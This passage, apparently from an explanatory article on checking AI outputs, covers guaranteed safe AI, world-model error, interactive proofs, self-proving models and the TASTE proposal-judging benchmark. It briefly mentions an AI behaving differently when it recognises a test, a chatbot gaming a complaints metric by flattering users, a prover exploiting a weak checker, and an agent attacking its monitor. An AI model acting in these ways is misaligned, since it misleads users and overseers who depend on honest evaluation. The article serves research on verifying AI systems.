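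Finally, the system recommends spending the test budget on icy roads rather than crowded streets. The best choice depends on which faults are likely, how serious they would be and what the company would learn from each test. A program could check the estimated cost, but experts have not agreed on a formula for judging which experiment is better, so the system has no theorem to prove.

### Guaranteed safe AI

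Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. They argue that testing alone can't provide these, because testers may miss a failure and an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Their approach has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
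- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the braking example, the world model contains the assumptions about the brakes, the specification requires the vehicle to stop before reaching an obstacle, and the verifier accepts or rejects each speed the AI system suggests. The verifier needs no information about how the AI system works internally, just as a kernel needs no information about a proof's author.

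Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels from each scale.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Only assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
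| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only the top three of the verifier's eleven levels give strong guarantees. A checker of a few hundred lines of code can check the proof, so people don't have to read it.

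One proposal for a real self-driving car combines a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority with a world model that covers other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. While the car is moving, monitors would test whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption failed, a backup system with a simpler specification would take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe.

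Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had made a related argument in 2023. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the two want to build safe systems from the hardware up, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Each sensor, memory and processor would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and the proof for a larger system would build on those of its parts. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that AI systems have written or extracted from a network.

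Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. These seem more practical than a proof about harm in general. But a proof about the synthesizer could show only that it refuses every sequence its specification forbids, and biologists would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous.

### What if the world model is wrong?

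An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. The guarantee for that hour is about 96.5% if ε is one in a million, and about 70% if ε is one in 100,000.

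Someone also has to know ε, and a good average record may not be enough to estimate it. An AI system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to find situations where the model is too optimistic, much as an attacker looks for the rare file that a kernel wrongly accepts. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make a world model safe, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

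People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the plan to be safe for all of it. This avoids predicting what a pedestrian will do, but it can make the vehicle very slow. If somebody might step out two metres ahead at any moment, a vehicle with the brakes described above can't safely go faster than about 13 kilometres per hour.

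Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But people might be unable to read or audit the system's own model, and a system can cause great harm without predicting the world well. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them. For example, a reader of the braking theorem can see the figure it assumes for the brakes and ask whether that figure holds in rain.

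### Can anyone specify harm?

Suppose a company wants a guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The company could substitute something easier to measure, such as complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). For example, the chatbot could reduce complaints by telling people what they want to hear. Learning the specification from human choices has a similar weakness, because even unlimited data can fit several sets of preferences.

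Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can start with narrower tasks and specify a whole system rather than each part. Nobody can formally define correct pedestrian recognition for every camera image, but "the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian" is much easier to formalize. AI systems could also help people find cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

They add, correctly, that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal target. But people usually keep testing a system they trained on an imperfect target. A proof that a system meets a flawed specification could lead them to stop testing.

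### Can anyone prove things about a large neural network?

It is very hard to prove anything about all the possible outputs of a large neural network, because the network has billions of parameters and no readable design. The verifier can instead check each output before anyone acts on it. In the braking example, a short program can reject an unsafe speed without examining the network that produced it. Checking is harder when the output is a long program or a plan for the next year.

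Understanding how the network works internally can also help shorten the proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) reports that Gross and colleagues got stronger guarantees this way, but that their method did not yet scale to larger problems and models such as those it studies.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI systems to take over much of the work of writing proofs, and for ordinary software this has happened. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries fit their framework well. The specification is that the software doesn't crash, and the world model is a mathematical description of the processor and operating system.

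Work on models of the physical world is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers can learn world models with a measurable error and use learned models to improve an agent's behaviour with safety guarantees. But it presents agents that learn formally analysable models as a "vision". In October 2026 Yu was still identifying the measurements that would connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

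### Catching a false claim with random questions

Some methods keep the untrusted prover but replace the written proof with a conversation. Suppose a colour-blind person has two cards that look identical to them, and somebody claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the cards, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" If the colours differ, the other person can always answer correctly. If they don't, that person can only guess. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with probability

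1/2²⁰ ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The one-in-a-million figure for two kernels depended on their failing independently. Here we can assume independence because the colour-blind person tosses a new coin each time and keeps the result secret.

This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. It guarantees *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *soundness*, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can make the verifier accept a false claim with more than a small, known probability. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) contrasts interactive proofs with written certificates, which the verifier checks passively, like a proof in a book.

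A prover can convince a verifier of a claim through conversation, even when nobody knows a short certificate for it. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. The winning strategy may be far too long to write down, but a powerful prover could still convince a much weaker verifier of the answer.

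The report also describes "arguments", a relaxed version that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Anyone who relies on one has to assume that the AI system can't do certain very hard calculations.

These methods are also useful in software verification. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a model checker, a program that examines the possible states of a system. The soundness guarantee can itself be formally proved, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) does this in Isabelle for a well-known interactive proof.

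### Models that prove their own answers

An AI model that scores 90% on an algebra test may still get a particular question wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give each answer with a proof that a fixed verifier can check. They tested this on computing greatest common divisors.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. The proof consists of two numbers, −3 and 7, because

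(−3) × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1071 and 462, and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. A model that answered 7 could not prove it, because any combination of this form is a multiple of 21. For this task the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the model outputs.

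Amit and colleagues trained small models on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

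The model that was best at proving its answers would prove about 960 of every 1,000. Of the other 40, about 26 would be correct and 14 wrong, but the verifier would reject them all, so the user couldn't tell which were which. The soundness guarantee covers every possible question and every model, including a dishonest one. The 96% success rate is only an average, and it could fall if users asked different kinds of questions.

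The main limitation is that somebody has to write a reliable verifier for each task. Amit and colleagues also trained a separate model for each ability, although they suggest that one model could learn to satisfy several verifiers.

When nobody can write a verifier, developers can train another model to act as one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies these learned verifiers, and other researchers have proposed debates, in which two models defend different answers before a judge. These methods may work well in practice, but a learned verifier doesn't automatically have the soundness guarantee of a hand-written one, because a prover may find arguments that lead it to accept a false claim.

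A human verifier has the same problem, because a person who misunderstands the subject may ask ten questions and miss the same error every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who may make mistakes while questioning a model about its answer, and examines whether a guarantee holds against every strategy the model might use or only on average.

### Can AI systems judge research proposals?

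*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. This is a useful test of judgement because nobody can prove in advance which proposal is better, and a bad choice can waste months of work.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal would measure whether an AI agent could attack its monitoring system more successfully if it noticed clues such as delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

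The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Because there are so few pairs overall, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is only narrowly better than guessing.

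Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite being instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' average score on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

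In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the people had discussed their choices while the models had not. One of the study's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that both people and models could do better with more time.

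The human figure also depends on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which suggests that on an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert may predict another's preference little better than chance. Discussion and strong confidence together raised agreement to 68%, and the larger gap in scores raised it further.

Agreement also doesn't show that a judgment is right, because nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which was more useful. *TastyBench* instead uses the rate at which a published paper gains citations. This measure doesn't depend on a panel's preferences, but it may reward fashionable work as well as useful work.

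Asking many copies of a model to vote would probably help little, because they would share many of its mistakes. On the 18 pairs where Fable 5 did worst, voting would probably make the results worse.

Rewarding a model for passing *TASTE* could also teach it to please the ten researchers rather than choose better experiments. Meituan's prover similarly exploited a weak checker, but the company could correct the checker. With research proposals, developers may not discover the mistake until someone has spent months on a bad experiment.

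For work like this, people still have to rely partly on the record of whoever gives the advice. They can reduce that reliance by checking the parts they can. The vehicle company, for example, could verify the software that runs its road tests, publish the data and ask another team to repeat the analysis. That would make the icy-road results more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the company should have tested icy roads first. To judge that advice, the company could compare the AI system's earlier recommendations with the test results that followed, provided the system doesn't give better advice when it recognizes that it's being evaluated.
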